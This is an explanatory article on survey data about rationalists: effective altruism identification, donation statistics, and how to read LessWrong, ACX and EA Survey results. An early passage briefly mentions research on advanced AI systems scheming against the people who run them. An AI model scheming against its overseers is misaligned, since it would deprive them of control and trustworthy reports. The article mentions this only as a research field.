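# Effective altruism, charitable giving and AI safety careers in surveys of the rationalist community

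## Which surveys ask rationalists about altruism and AI safety?

The rationalist community is a loose international network of people who try to reason and decide better. It formed around LessWrong, a discussion website that opened in 2009. The site grew out of Overcoming Bias, a blog where the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote about common errors of judgement. Yudkowsky's essays from those years, known as the Sequences, are the closest thing the community has to a shared textbook. In LessWrong's 2024 reader survey, 41% of respondents said they had read all or nearly all of them. Many members also follow the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, whose blog was Slate Star Codex until 2020 and is now Astral Codex Ten (ACX). Readers of both sites hold meetups around the world.

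Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. They compare causes (problem areas such as global health, animal welfare or the risks of AI) and put money or working time where they expect it to achieve most. The movement took shape between about 2007 and 2011 around the charity evaluator GiveWell and Giving What We Can, an Oxford group whose members pledge to donate a tenth of their income.

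AI safety is research, policy and support work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. AI alignment is the part concerned with making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend.

LessWrong and effective altruism overlapped from the start, partly through Yudkowsky. He co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, and he wrote the Sequences partly so that readers could think clearly about the dangers of superhuman AI. The institute came to work on those dangers and was funded by donors, so early LessWrong readers who worried about AI had an obvious place to donate. In 2009, before effective altruism had its name, Yudkowsky was also telling readers to separate giving that feels good from giving that does the most good. The two groups also lean the same way in ethics. *2022 Survey Results*, the write-up of that year's LessWrong survey, reports that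 62% of those who answered leaned towards consequentialism, the view that an act is right or wrong because of its results. The figure was the same in 2024.

AI safety has since become a field that employs people. *Open Thread 450*, the September 2026 post in which Alexander reminded readers to fill in that year's ACX survey, also advertised jobs at Apollo Research, which works on the risk of advanced AI systems scheming against the people who run them.

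### The LessWrong census

According to *The LessWrong Community Census*, the page that gathers the results, Alexander started the series and other volunteers later took it over. The page lists arguing from real data as the census's first purpose, ahead of knowing who uses the site. No institution backs the census, so the series has gaps and changes of management. The opening dates and organisers below come from LessWrong's *Surveys*, an index of survey posts.

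| Census | Opened | Organiser | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | May 2009 | Scott Alexander | 166 |
| 2011 | November 2011 | Scott Alexander | 1,090 |
| 2012 | November 2012 | Scott Alexander | 1,195 |
| 2013 | November 2013 | Scott Alexander | 1,636 |
| 2014 | October 2014 | Scott Alexander | 1,503 |
| 2016 | March 2016 | Elo, with analysis by namespace | 3,083 |
| 2017 | September 2017 | namespace | about 300 |
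| 2020 | June 2020 | B Jacobs | 61 |
| 2022 | January 2023 | Screwtape | 186 |
| 2023 | December 2023 | Screwtape | 558 |
| 2024 | December 2024 | Screwtape | 279 |
| 2025 | December 2025 | Screwtape | no results listed |

Elo, namespace, B Jacobs and Screwtape are usernames. The 2016 round was a "diaspora" survey, also aimed at people who had moved from LessWrong to other blogs and forums, which probably accounts for some of its size. The 2020 round was a short demographic poll. Screwtape, who coordinates ACX meetups and does not work for LessWrong, revived the general census. The "2022" edition opened on 30 January 2023, and 172 of its 186 responses arrived in the first week.

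Publicity explains much of the change in the number of responses since then. *2023 Survey Results* (Screwtape, 2024) describes advertising the survey in one place after another and tracking how many new responses each notice brought in over the next day or two. That survey received three times as many responses as the previous one. Screwtape hoped for more than a thousand responses in 2024, but had a busy December, promoted the census less and got half as many as the year before.

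The share of respondents who had taken an earlier census also rose, from a quarter in 2022 to 31% in 2023 and 52% in 2024. Some of that rise is to be expected, since there had been two recent censuses by 2024, but almost none between 2017 and 2022. The median respondent had been in the community for five years in both 2022 and 2024, so the later sample has a larger share of repeat respondents but not clearly a larger share of long-time members.

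The 2025 census closed in January 2026, and Screwtape planned to analyze it later that month. LessWrong's index, whose newest entry is from February 2026, lists no results from the 2025 census. The latest results listed there are from the 2024 census and describe the community as it was almost two years ago.

### The ACX survey and the EA Survey

Alexander's own survey is more than ten times the size of any recent census. It drew 649 people in 2014, about 5,500 in 2017 and more than 8,000 in each of 2018, 2019 and 2020, including two of the years when nobody ran a LessWrong census. Participation has since fallen; *ACX Survey Results 2024* reports 5,981 respondents and *ACX Survey Results 2025* reports 5,975. About 5,500 of the 2025 respondents let Alexander publish their answers, so anyone can check how answers correlate, though the public file caps incomes at a million dollars and omits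 some of the more sensitive questions.

The ACX survey's numbers are steadier partly because of how it reaches people. Every ACX subscriber gets it by email, whereas LessWrong's readers use different parts of the site, and some read only the posts about AI while others skip them. Alexander also offers a small incentive. In *Take the 2025 ACX Survey*, he promised free one-year subscriptions to five randomly chosen respondents for completing a survey that took 20 to 30 minutes. The 2025 survey closed in early January 2025, so it is best compared with the 2024 LessWrong census.

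In *Open Thread 450*, Alexander expected to close the 2026 ACX survey around the end of that week in September. Its results do not appear to have been published, which leaves 2025 as the latest round with published answers.

ACX percentages describe the readers of a popular blog, many of whom would not call themselves rationalists. When asked in 2025 whether they identified as a "Less Wronger" or rationalist, 13% said yes, 44% said "sorta" and 44% said no. The two surveys also share respondents. *2022 Survey Results* reports that 48% of the people who answered the question had also taken that year's ACX survey, so agreement between the two series comes partly from the same people answering both.

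The third source is the EA Survey, which the research group Rethink Priorities now runs. It goes to people already involved in effective altruism and asks about causes and careers in more detail than the rationalist surveys do. It has also recruited on LessWrong, whose index lists invitations to take it from 2014, 2015, 2018, 2019 and 2020. Rationalists who had little to do with effective altruism had no particular reason to respond, so at best the results represent rationalists who are also effective altruists.

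### What the questionnaires asked

The LessWrong censuses have never had a fixed set of questions on altruism. The 2009 survey predates the term "effective altruism". By 2015 the census had enough data for the writer Gwern Branwen to post an analysis of effective altruists' donations, and the 2016 results included a section on charity and effective altruism. Among the recent rounds, those of 2022 and 2024 best show how the wording changed, and the table compares them with the 2025 ACX survey's question on effective altruism.

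| Subject | Survey | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA identification | LessWrong 2022 | Boxes to tick for adjacent communities, effective altruism among them | 104 |
| EA identification | LessWrong 2024 | "Do you consider yourself a member of the following communities?" (yes, sorta or no for each) | 265 |
| EA identification | ACX 2025 | "Do you identify as an effective altruist?" (yes, sorta or no) | 5,530 |
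| Donations | LessWrong 2022 | Amount given to charity | 115 |
| Donations | LessWrong 2024 | Dollars "donated to charity over the past year" | 160 |
| Causes | LessWrong 2024 | Whether the respondent had ever donated to Lightcone, which runs LessWrong | 246 |
| AI work | LessWrong 2022 | Field of work, with "Computers (AI)" as one option | 178 |
| AI work | LessWrong 2024 | "In what field do you currently work or study?" (same option) | 267 |
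| AI work | LessWrong 2024 | Membership of the AI alignment community (yes, sorta or no) | 260 |
| AI work | LessWrong 2024 | "What is the most important problem in your field?" and why the respondent is not working on it | free text |

The census asks about belonging to a community, while the ACX survey asks about identity, so someone who accepts every principle of effective altruism but never attends its events or uses its forums could truthfully answer no to the census and yes to ACX. The change from tick boxes to a three-way answer between 2022 and 2024 makes answers even harder to compare, because the later form has a separate option for half-hearted members, and nobody can tell how many of them ticked the box before.

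The two censuses contain almost nothing about causes. Neither reports a ranking of problem areas or a list of the charities that people gave to. The Lightcone question is the only one about a named recipient, and it concerns the community's own website.

The published results for 2022, 2023 and 2024 also contain no direct question about employment in AI safety. The category "Computers (AI)" would include an engineer who works on shopping recommendations but not a lawyer who works full-time on AI regulation. The 2025 questionnaire probably did not add a direct question. Screwtape built it from the 2024 set and allotted three questions to work and education, the same number that 2024 had used for job status, field and highest degree, and the announced changes included nothing on AI safety jobs. The titles in LessWrong's index do not show whether the 2016 or 2017 questionnaire asked about them.

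### How to read the results

Percentages in these surveys are shares of the people who answered a given question. In 2022, the 74 people who ticked effective altruism made up 71% of those who marked any community but only 40% of everyone who took the census. Many people skip the questions about money. In the 2024 census, only 160 of the 279 respondents said how much they had given to charity. For amounts, the median (the middle answer) is usually a better guide than the mean, which one extreme answer can distort. When the 2024 census asked for the number of interconnected rail stations in Tokyo, one person answered 25 billion. The mean was 103 million with that answer and 729 without it, while the median was 200 in both cases. A few very large donations skew the mean for giving in a similar way, though less severely. All answers are self-reported, and the only check on honesty is a question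 asking whether the respondent has been honest. All 258 people who answered it in 2024 said yes.

All of these surveys rely on volunteers, who differ from the people who choose not to respond. Alexander noticed a possible example when ACX data showed men and women thinking about ancient Rome equally often, while a YouGov poll found that men did so more. In *Open Thread 349* he suggested that women who read ACX might be unusually interested in history, though the two polls had also worded the question differently. Answers about altruism could be skewed in a similar way, since people who will spend half an hour on a community's questionnaire may well be the ones who give to its charities or work on its causes. Comparisons between years are even less reliable. When a census goes from 3,083 respondents to 61 and back up to 558, the kind of person it reaches has very likely changed too, so a share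 can move without anybody changing their mind. Chance adds more uncertainty, since even a truly random sample of 265 people would leave a share of one quarter uncertain by about five percentage points in each direction. A gap of three or four points between two recent censuses is therefore weak evidence of a real difference. The same gap between two ACX surveys of almost 6,000 people is too large to put down to chance, though it could still come from a change in who reads the blog.

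## How many respondents call themselves effective altruists?

In the December 2024 LessWrong census, 26% of the people who answered called themselves members of the effective altruism community and another 31% said "sorta". In the 2014 census, 36% said yes. The difference may not reflect a decline, because the 2014 question asked whether people identified as effective altruists and offered no "sorta", and the format has changed twice since then. The table gives the figures from six censuses.

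| Census | Form of the question | Said yes | Share of those who answered | Share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Effective altruist: yes or no | 468 | 34.6% of 1,351 | 28.6% |
| 2014 | Self-identify as an effective altruist: yes or no | 422 | 35.8% of 1,180 | 28.1% |
| 2016 | "Do you self-identify as an Effective Altruist?" (yes or no) | 665 | 39.2% of 1,695 | 21.6% |
| 2022 | Boxes to tick for adjacent communities | 74 | 71.2% of about 104 who marked any community | 39.8% |
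| 2023 | Member of the community: yes, sorta or no | 153 (and 188 "sorta") | 28.2% of 542 (and 34.7% "sorta") | 27.4% |
| 2024 | Member of the community: yes, sorta or no | 69 (and 81 "sorta") | 26.0% of 265 (and 30.6% "sorta") | 24.7% |

The last two columns differ because some people skip questions. About 17% of respondents skipped this one in 2013, 45% in 2016 and 3% in 2023. Skipping a yes-or-no question is not the same as answering no, so the share of those who answered is normally the better figure, except in 2022, when the survey used tick boxes.

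### Yes or no, 2013 to 2016

The census first asked about effective altruism in 2013, when 28.6% of respondents called themselves effective altruists. Alexander's *2014 Survey Results* reports 28.1%. Both percentages include people who gave no answer in the total (286 people in 2013), and leaving them out raises both figures to about 35%. Alexander remarked that the numbers had barely moved despite some impressive outreach by effective altruists, which is true whether or not those people are counted.

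Gwern Branwen pooled the two years in *LWer Effective Altruism donations, 2013–2014*, dropping everybody in the 2014 file who reported having taken an earlier survey to avoid counting anyone twice. Of those left who answered the question, 564 (32%) said they were effective altruists and 1,202 said they were not. The pooled share is lower than the share in either year, probably because the people Branwen removed were keener on effective altruism than the newcomers who stayed in. If the 2013 part of the file resembles the published 2013 results, only about a quarter of the 2014 newcomers called themselves effective altruists. The 2014 newcomers in Branwen's file were also less likely to say they took part in the effective altruism community, at 9% compared with 16% of everyone who answered that year.

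So a census that draws more of its old hands should find more effective altruists, even if nobody's views have changed.

The next large census was the 2016 diaspora survey. *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* reports an increase of 11 percentage points since 2014 but warns that the comparison is doubtful because the 2014 percentages did not add up to 100. The comparison is indeed flawed, because the 2016 figure of 39.2% is a share of those who answered the question, while the 2014 figure of 28.1% is a share of all respondents. Among those who answered, the share rose from 35.8% to 39.2%, a difference that chance alone could nearly explain. Among all respondents, it fell by more than six points, because so many of the 3,083 people in the 2016 survey did not answer the question.

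The 2014 and 2016 censuses also asked whether people took part in the effective altruism community. In 2014, 191 people did, and in 2016, 314 did, less than half as many as claimed the label in each year. The 2023 and 2024 censuses asked instead about membership of a community, which is somewhere between calling oneself an effective altruist (39% in 2016) and taking part (18%). The 2023 figure of 28% is therefore a fall if compared with the share who claimed the label in 2016, but a rise if compared with the share who took part.

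The share of respondents who call themselves effective altruists also depends on where a census finds them. The 2016 results give this share by where people spent their time, in groups that overlap.

| Community (2016) | Effective altruists | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Effective Altruism Hub | 86 of 99 | 87% |
| Rationalist Facebook | 89 of 151 | 59% |
| LessWrong meetups | 109 of 216 | 50% |
| Rationalist Tumblr | 175 of 352 | 50% |
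| Slate Star Codex | 343 of 837 | 41% |
| LessWrong | 136 of 354 | 38% |
| Hacker News | 91 of 253 | 36% |
| LessWrong chat channel (#lesswrong) | 19 of 77 | 25% |

People who met other rationalists in person, or talked to them on Facebook and Tumblr, were more likely to call themselves effective altruists than people who used the LessWrong website. A census that spreads through meetups will therefore find a higher share than one that relies on a notice on LessWrong's front page. Even at the Effective Altruism Hub, a site built for the movement, 13 of the 99 people did not call themselves effective altruists.

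### The 71% in 2022

The next figure in the table, from six years later, is the most misleading. *2022 Survey Results* gives 71.2% for effective altruism, and the following year's figure was 28.2%. Comparing the two would suggest that well over half of the community's effective altruists had left within a year.

The 2022 form listed some adjacent communities and let people tick as many as they liked. Effective altruism got 74 ticks, Slate Star Codex and ACX together got 62, and every other community got ten or fewer. The 2022 percentages are shares of the roughly 104 people who ticked at least one community. They exclude people who belonged to none of the communities and left every box empty, even though that amounted to a "no". In 2023 the same people would have clicked "no" beside effective altruism and been included in the total.

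About 82 of the 186 respondents marked nothing on the list. Nearly all of them must have seen it and left it blank, since 181 people answered a question about meetups in the same part of the questionnaire. The share of effective altruists in 2022 was therefore 74 out of 181 to 186 people, or about 40%, almost the same as in 2016.

That still leaves a gap between 40% and the 28% of 2023, which the new "sorta" option can account for. With only a box to tick, half-hearted effective altruists had to either claim the label or reject it. If about one in three of the 188 people who answered "sorta" in 2023 would have ticked a plain box, the two years would match. Nobody asked them, so the one in three is a guess, though a plausible one.

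### From 2023 to 2024

The two latest censuses offered the same three answers, so their figures can be compared directly. The share saying yes fell from 28.2% to 26.0%. Random samples of 542 and 265 people, the numbers who answered in the two years, would often differ by that much even if the population hadn't changed. The margin of error on the difference is about 6.5 points either way, so the true change could be anywhere from a fall of nearly nine points to a rise of about four.

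The share saying no changed more, rising from 37.1% to 43.4%, which is just within the margin of about seven points. The share saying no to forecasting, the hobby of making and scoring predictions, rose even more, from 51% to 62%, while the share saying yes to membership of the ACX community held steady at about a third. The 2024 census probably reached a somewhat different mix of people, so the rise may not reflect a retreat from effective altruism.

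The one known change in the mix of respondents is that the share who had taken an earlier census rose from 31% in 2023 to just over half in 2024. In 2014, returning respondents were more likely to be effective altruists. If that is still true, the change should have raised the 2024 figure, but the figure fell slightly. The two samples also overlap because some people answered in both years, so the margins above are approximate.

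The 2023 format change has less effect on comparisons within each census. In 2022, 74 people ticked effective altruism and 62 ticked ACX, Alexander's blog. ACX led by 185 to 153 in 2023 and by 87 to 69 in 2024. Effective altruism may have become somewhat less popular relative to ACX. But its 12-tick lead in 2022 could be due to chance, and Screwtape advertised the 2023 census in new places, which may have changed who responded.

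### How strongly people identify

Respondents to the 2023 census also rated how well various labels, including "longtermist", fitted them on a scale from 1 to 7. Longtermism is the view that improving the distant future is a central moral priority, because far more people may live in the future than are alive now. Many effective altruists hold this view, and it gives them a reason to worry about anything that could end humanity early.

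| Label (2023) | Mean rating | Gave 5 or more | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationalist | 5.4 | 78% | 473 |
| Good person | 4.8 | 63% | 470 |
| Contrarian | 4.1 | 44% | 457 |
| Effective altruist | 4.0 | 44% | 469 |
| Longtermist | 4.0 | 43% | 461 |

The mean answer for "effective altruist" was exactly at the midpoint of the scale, but answers varied widely. A fifth of respondents gave it a 6 or 7, another fifth gave it a 1 or 2, and the most common answer was 5. "Rationalist" was much more popular, as one would expect in a survey of LessWrong readers, and about as many people leaned towards "contrarian" as towards "effective altruist".

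The ratings fit the answers to the three-way question reasonably well. The share who put themselves above the midpoint, 44%, falls between the 28% who said yes to membership and the 63% who said yes or "sorta". It is also close to the 39% to 40% from the two-way questions of 2016 and 2022. The best single estimate is about two in five for census-takers who lean towards the label, and about a quarter for those who claim it without qualification.

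### ACX readers

Readers of Alexander's blog claim the label less often. In the 2025 ACX survey, about 12% of 5,530 respondents said they identified as effective altruists, and about a third said "sorta". The share saying yes is less than half that in the 2024 LessWrong census, even though the ACX question is only about identity and should be easier to say yes to than a question about membership. The 12% still amounts to about 660 people, more than twice the number who took the 2024 census.

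The 12% who called themselves effective altruists is close to the 13% of ACX readers who called themselves rationalists, so the figure is low partly because most of the audience came for the writing.

Among Slate Star Codex readers who took the 2016 LessWrong census, 41% called themselves effective altruists, a much higher share than in the 2025 ACX survey. This is partly because the 2016 census had no "sorta" option, and adding the two positive answers from 2025 raises the ACX figure to about 45%. The rest of the gap may come from selection, since blog readers who fill in a LessWrong questionnaire are more attached to the community than those who answer a survey sent by email.

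Alexander's question is the best candidate for a long series with stable wording. An undated *SSC Survey* form from the Slate Star Codex years includes the question "Do you identify as an effective altruist?", with the same wording as in 2025. It appears among questions about group labels, including transhumanism, feminism and neoreaction (an anti-democratic political movement that was active online at the time). Alexander's posts do not track the answers over time. Neither *ACX Survey Results 2024* nor *ACX Survey Results 2025* gives the shares for effective altruism in its text, but both link to response summaries and data files. Building the series would require taking the shares from each year's files and checking that both the question and the answer options stayed the same.

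### How many effective altruists came from LessWrong?

The share of rationalists who are effective altruists is weak evidence about the share of effective altruists who are rationalists. If effective altruism had a million members, a quarter of LessWrong users could belong to it and still be a tiny fraction of its members.

LessWrong drew many people into effective altruism in the movement's early years. *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists* (Hurford, Reese and colleagues) found that 255 of 813 self-described effective altruists (31%) had first heard of the movement through LessWrong. The next most common sources were friends (119) and Giving What We Can (82). On a question that allowed several answers, 316 people said LessWrong had drawn them further in, and 267 said GiveWell had.

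These figures probably overstate LessWrong's importance. The organisers shared the survey on LessWrong but not on the websites of GiveWell, Giving What We Can or 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good. LessWrong sent the survey more respondents than any other source, and those respondents had very likely often learned about effective altruism there. Hurford and colleagues made this point and expected LessWrong's share to drop in an unbiased sample, but could not say how far.

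A rough comparison with the estimated size of the movement also suggests a large overlap. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated in 2014 that there were between one and two thousand effective altruists worldwide. In the 2013 LessWrong census, 468 people accepted the label, roughly a quarter to a half of that total. Not all 468 would have met Todd's idea of an effective altruist, since anyone can tick yes on a questionnaire. But even if only half did, LessWrong readers would have made up more than a tenth of the movement.

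By 2018 LessWrong was no longer the top answer. In that year's EA Survey, people most often named 80,000 Hours as important in getting them involved. Among those who identified as effective altruists, the next most common answers were GiveWell, books and articles, and personal contacts. The 2014 survey worded the question differently and recruited respondents differently, so the size of the change is uncertain. A shift away from LessWrong is plausible, because 80,000 Hours and other dedicated organisations had since been finding people who had never read a rationalist blog.

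Fewer people find LessWrong through effective altruism than the reverse. In the 2023 census, 21 people (4%) had found LessWrong through an effective altruism site, as had 13 (5%) in 2024. *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's long fan fiction, brought in 28% of respondents in 2023 and 22% in 2024. The route through effective altruism seems to be recent, since 20 of the 21 people in 2023 had joined the community within the previous five years.

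In the 2023 census, only 16 respondents wrote in effective altruism as the most important community in their lives, compared with 33 who wrote some version of "rationality" and 40 who named their family.

### Did the collapse of FTX put people off the label?

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of effective altruism's largest donors and its best-known example of someone who got rich to give the money away. It went bankrupt in November 2022 with billions of dollars of customers' money missing, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. A scandal this large could have made people stop calling themselves effective altruists.

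The drop from 71% in the 2022 census to 28% in 2023 cannot be evidence that the FTX collapse led fewer respondents to call themselves effective altruists. Apart from the problem with the denominator, the 2022 census opened on 30 January 2023, more than two months after the bankruptcy. Its respondents already knew about FTX when they answered, and about 40% of them still ticked the box.

The most recent figure from before the collapse is from 2016, when 39% said yes. A survey almost seven years later found nearly the same result, which rules out a large, lasting drop from the 2016 level. The collapse could still have had an effect if identification had climbed to, for example, 50% by the summer of 2022, when the movement had more money and press attention than ever, and then fallen back. Identification could also have stayed flat. The census has no data from those years to show which happened.

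The scandal may also have had a slow effect, with people gradually ceasing to identify as effective altruists without ever deciding to leave. The fall between the 2023 and 2024 censuses, where such an effect might appear, is within sampling error, and forecasting, which had no comparable scandal, declined more than effective altruism did.

Alexander's surveys could provide a better test, since thousands of people took them both before and after the collapse. If the question and its answer options stayed the same, samples of that size would be large enough to detect a change of just over one percentage point in the share saying yes. The cause would still be debatable, because Alexander moved from Slate Star Codex to ACX in between, which changed some of his readership.

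### Agreeing with the ideas but refusing the name

Some people think effective altruism is right but do not call themselves effective altruists. One LessWrong commenter questioned the finding that only 28.6% of census respondents accepted the label. If effective altruism only means that altruism should be effective, the commenter asked, did the other 71.4% believe it should be ineffective? (The 71.4% included people who skipped the question, but more than half of all respondents answered no.) The commenter's own answer was that the name implies more than its definition. Someone might care more about keeping paintings in a museum than about sanitation in poor villages, and want to save the paintings as cheaply as possible. That person reasons about costs as an effective altruist does, but few effective altruists would recognise them as one.

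By the 2016 census, 89% of those who answered knew what effective altruism was. Asked for their overall opinion of it, 809 people said positive and 535 said mostly positive, which together made up 79% of the answers. Only 6% were negative or mostly negative. Since 665 people identified as effective altruists, at least 679 of the 1,344 who viewed the movement favourably did not, even if all 665 viewed it favourably. Those 679 were 40% of everyone who gave an opinion. People can have a good opinion of the movement without agreeing with its principles or wanting to join it.

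One common explanation for why sympathisers refuse the label is modesty. To some people, calling oneself an effective altruist sounds like claiming to be a good person, and it implies that everybody outside the group is neither effective nor altruistic. The 2023 ratings give some reason to doubt that this is the main obstacle on LessWrong, because respondents were readier to describe themselves as good people (4.8 on average) than as effective altruists (4.0). But questionnaires are anonymous, and people may be shyer in company.

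In 2016, respondents who called themselves effective altruists were more likely than others to have felt moral anxiety over effective altruism. This counts against the idea that people keep away because the movement makes them feel guilty about how they use their money. In a breakdown by identity and donations, 249 of 563 effective altruists were anxious (44%), compared with 244 of 923 others (26%). Overall, 30% of respondents said they had felt this anxiety, and another 11% said they had but only because they worried about everything. However, anyone whom guilt had driven away early may have stopped thinking about the subject by the time of the survey.

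A general dislike of joining things probably explains more. Respondents to the 2024 census had just answered dozens of questions in LessWrong's own survey, yet only 45% said they were members of the LessWrong community, while 42% said "sorta" and 12% said no. Given that reluctance, the fact that only 26% call themselves effective altruists looks less like a rejection of that neighbouring movement.

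The 2018 EA Survey compared respondents who identified as effective altruists with those who only subscribed to the ideas. It used three yes-or-no questions: whether respondents were aware of effective altruism, whether they broadly subscribed to its basic ideas, and whether they could "however loosely" be described as effective altruists. The analysis called the 2,582 people who said yes to all three "identifiers". Another 302, about 10%, said yes to the first two and no to the last, and were called "subscribers".

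The two groups were alike in age, gender, ethnicity, religion and employment. They differed in how much they had to do with the movement.

| 2018 EA Survey | Identifiers | Subscribers |
|---|---|---|
| Involved since before 2014 | 21% | 9% |
| Member of a local group | 33% | 7% |
| Volunteer for an effective altruism cause | 32% | 14% |
| Say effective altruism has changed or will change their career | 78% | about half |
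| Rank AI risk as the top cause | 16% | 9% |
| Rank climate change as the top cause | 13% | 19% |

Identifiers were also more likely to have pledged a tenth of their income. This suggests that the label reflects a difference in behaviour, and that counting only people who use it will mostly capture the more committed supporters. Many subscribers had not joined the community and knew little about it. More than half belonged to no effective altruism group, online or local, and 59% did not know of a local one. When asked how welcoming the community was, they most often answered "I don't know".

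Readers of the analysis objected that the phrase "however loosely" sets a low bar and that the question asks how a person could be described, not how they describe themselves. Some people who would never call themselves effective altruists must have said yes, so more than 302 respondents agree with the ideas but refuse the name. One reader recognised themselves as a subscriber in the analysis, but realised on seeing the questions that the survey would have counted them as an identifier, because they volunteered and others would describe them as an effective altruist. This case suggests that volunteering may also lead to the label, in which case the higher rate of volunteering among identifiers is little evidence of how the label affects people.

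The 10% figure should not be applied to rationalists either, because people who fill in a survey of effective altruists have mostly accepted the name already. Among LessWrong readers in 2016, those who admired effective altruism but did not identify as effective altruists were at least as numerous as those who did. A possible explanation given in the 2018 comparison is that subscribers come to identify as effective altruists as they spend more time around the movement, which would fit the subscribers' later arrival. Confirming this would have required following the same people over several years, and the questions first appeared in that form in 2018.

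## How much do respondents give, and do effective altruists give more?

Half of the people who reported their donations in the December 2024 LessWrong census had given $300 or less to charity over the past year. A quarter had given $5,000 or more, the amount shown in the table as the upper quartile. In earlier rounds too, the median was low and the mean was many times higher, because a few respondents gave far more than the rest.

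| Census | Mean | Median | Upper quartile | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 and 2014, pooled | $1,071 | $50 | $400 | 1,599 of 2,253 |
| 2022 | $4,879 | $100 | $3,300 | 115 of 186 |
| 2023 | $10,733 | $100 | $2,000 | 298 of 558 |
| 2024 | $7,085 | $300 | $5,000 | 160 of 279 |

The pooled figures come from Branwen's *LWer Effective Altruism donations, 2013–2014*. The lower quartile was $0 in every row, so at least a quarter of those who answered gave nothing. In the full 2014 census, 450 of 1,265 people (36%) gave nothing.

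Of the 160 people who answered in 2024, 113 gave $2,500 or less and 17 gave more than $15,000. Those 17 must have given at least two-thirds of the $1.13 million total, because the reported brackets and median limit the other 143 to about $344,000 combined.

The rise in the median from $100 to $300 between 2023 and 2024 could be due to chance. With 160 answers, the true median could plausibly lie between the 42nd and 58th percentiles of the sample, and donation amounts rise steeply between those percentiles.

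### The 2023 mean

The mean for 2023 is the highest in the series, although that year's median and upper quartile are unremarkable. The high mean is explained by the wide spread of answers. The standard deviation, which measures spread around the mean, was $116,676 in 2023, more than five times the 2024 figure of $21,103.

A single donation of about $2 million would produce almost all of the published standard deviation of $116,676. When one answer is far larger than the rest, the standard deviation is roughly that answer divided by the square root of the number of answers, here 298. Respondents reported about $3.2 million altogether, so this donation would be nearly two-thirds of the total. Without that donation, the mean would fall to about $4,000, lower than in 2022 or 2024.

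Two answers of about $1.4 million each would also fit the summary figures, but three equal answers would have to total $3.5 million, which is more than all respondents reported combined. We can't tell from these figures whether the money was a real gift, a typing error or a joke. In each case, the 2023 mean is almost useless as a guide to what LessWrong readers usually give.

### People who skip the question

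Between 38% and 47% of respondents in the three recent censuses did not say how much they gave. Most of them were still answering other questions. In the same part of the 2024 form, 238 people answered a question about donating blood, but only 160 said how much they gave to charity and 153 reported their income. In 2023, 449 people answered the blood question and 298 the charity question. About a third of the people still filling in the form evidently preferred not to discuss money or did not know the amount.

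If everyone who skipped the question gave nothing, the median donation among all respondents would be $0 in 2022, 2023 and 2024. This assumption is probably too pessimistic, since people with large incomes or donations also have reasons to keep them private.

### Donations compared with income

Respondents also reported their income, which allows a rough estimate of the share they give away. Different people answered the donation and income questions, so the last column divides the average donation by the average income and does not describe a typical person.

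| Census | Median income | Mean income | Mean donation as a share of mean income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 and 2014, pooled | $33,000 | $75,356 | 1.4% |
| 2022 | $70,000 | $119,235 | 4.1% |
| 2023 | $60,000 | $91,983 | 11.7% (about 4% without the $2 million) |
| 2024 | $65,000 | $127,570 | 5.6% |

For comparison, Americans at almost every income level give between about 1.6% and 2.1% of their income, according to Meer and Priday (2020), as quoted by a commenter on Rethink Charity's report on donations in the 2019 EA Survey. LessWrong respondents as a group gave slightly less than that range in 2013–2014 and have given well above it since, because of large donors. A person with the median income and the median donation in 2024 would have given less than 0.5% of their income.

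A change in who responds explains more of the rise in incomes than small samples do. Students made up 40% of the pooled 2013–2014 sample, but about 20% of respondents in 2022, 26% in 2023 and 19% in 2024. The median age rose from 25 to 31. The rise in incomes puzzled Screwtape. *2022 Survey Results* compares that year's mean with earlier means of $50,913 in 2012, $73,226 in 2013, $54,129 in 2014 and $64,579 in 2016, and suggests that a few high earners can more easily pull up the mean of a small sample. But the median also roughly doubled, and it stayed high in the larger 2023 sample.

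### Did the median effective altruist give nothing?

In 2015 there was a dispute over whether the effective altruists in the census gave anything at all, started by a critic called su3su2u1 in an exchange archived as *Portrait of EAs I know*. The critic described someone who spent several hundred hours in 2013 arguing about the most effective way to donate, and then donated $200. When asked about the sample size, su3su2u1 admitted that the description was based on just a few people, but also reported that the median effective altruist in the LessWrong survey gave $0. In the survey of effective altruists themselves, $200 was apparently enough to put a person in the top 60%.

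The post disgusted the organiser of a student effective altruism club. Many of the club's members were in debt, and some were skipping meals to avoid borrowing more, but they could still research charities and write about them. The organiser thought that people with a stable income should give a tenth of it, and agreed that a rich person who gave $200 was a bad effective altruist, but objected to the assumption that people who gave less than $200 were rich.

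Alexander offered himself as an example, writing that five years earlier he would have been one of the enthusiasts who reported giving $0. He discovered effective altruism around the time he was in medical school, when he had almost no money, and wrote a widely read introduction to it while donating next to nothing. Once he had a paid hospital job, he began giving 10% of his salary, about $5,000 a year, and he hoped to give $25,000 to $50,000 a year as a fully qualified doctor.

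The median does not seem to have been $0, though his defence would explain it if it were. Branwen could not find the source of the claim and wondered whether su3su2u1 had used a tool that counted blank answers as zeros. That cannot be right for 2014, when 412 of the 422 effective altruists stated an amount. Another possible source is the published results for 2014, according to which 602 of the 947 people who reported both their income and their donations had donated nothing. That would make the median share of income donated zero, but it must be a slip, because only 450 people in the entire census reported giving nothing. Perhaps 602 was the number who gave something. The figure also covers all respondents, not just effective altruists, so the origin of the claim remains a guess.

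In the same results, effective altruists gave a mean of $2,503 and everybody else gave a mean of $523. Effective altruists were a third of the people who answered and gave about 70% of the money. However, a few large donors could have produced that gap, and su3su2u1's complaint was about the typical effective altruist.

### Branwen's test

In May 2015, Branwen reasoned that if effective altruists gave no more than other people, they were probably hypocrites and the movement was failing by its own standards. If Alexander was right, donations should rise with age and income, and effective altruists should give more than others of the same age and income.

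The pooled data covered 1,547 people from the 2013 census and 706 newcomers from 2014. Branwen found a median donation of $100 for effective altruists and $42.50 for everyone else. A rank-sum test then ranked all the donations by size and checked whether one group tended to rank higher. If the groups gave alike, a difference in ranks this large would arise by chance about once in 20 million times. The difference in dollars was small, though: across all possible pairs of one effective altruist and one other respondent, the effective altruist gave a median of $20 more.

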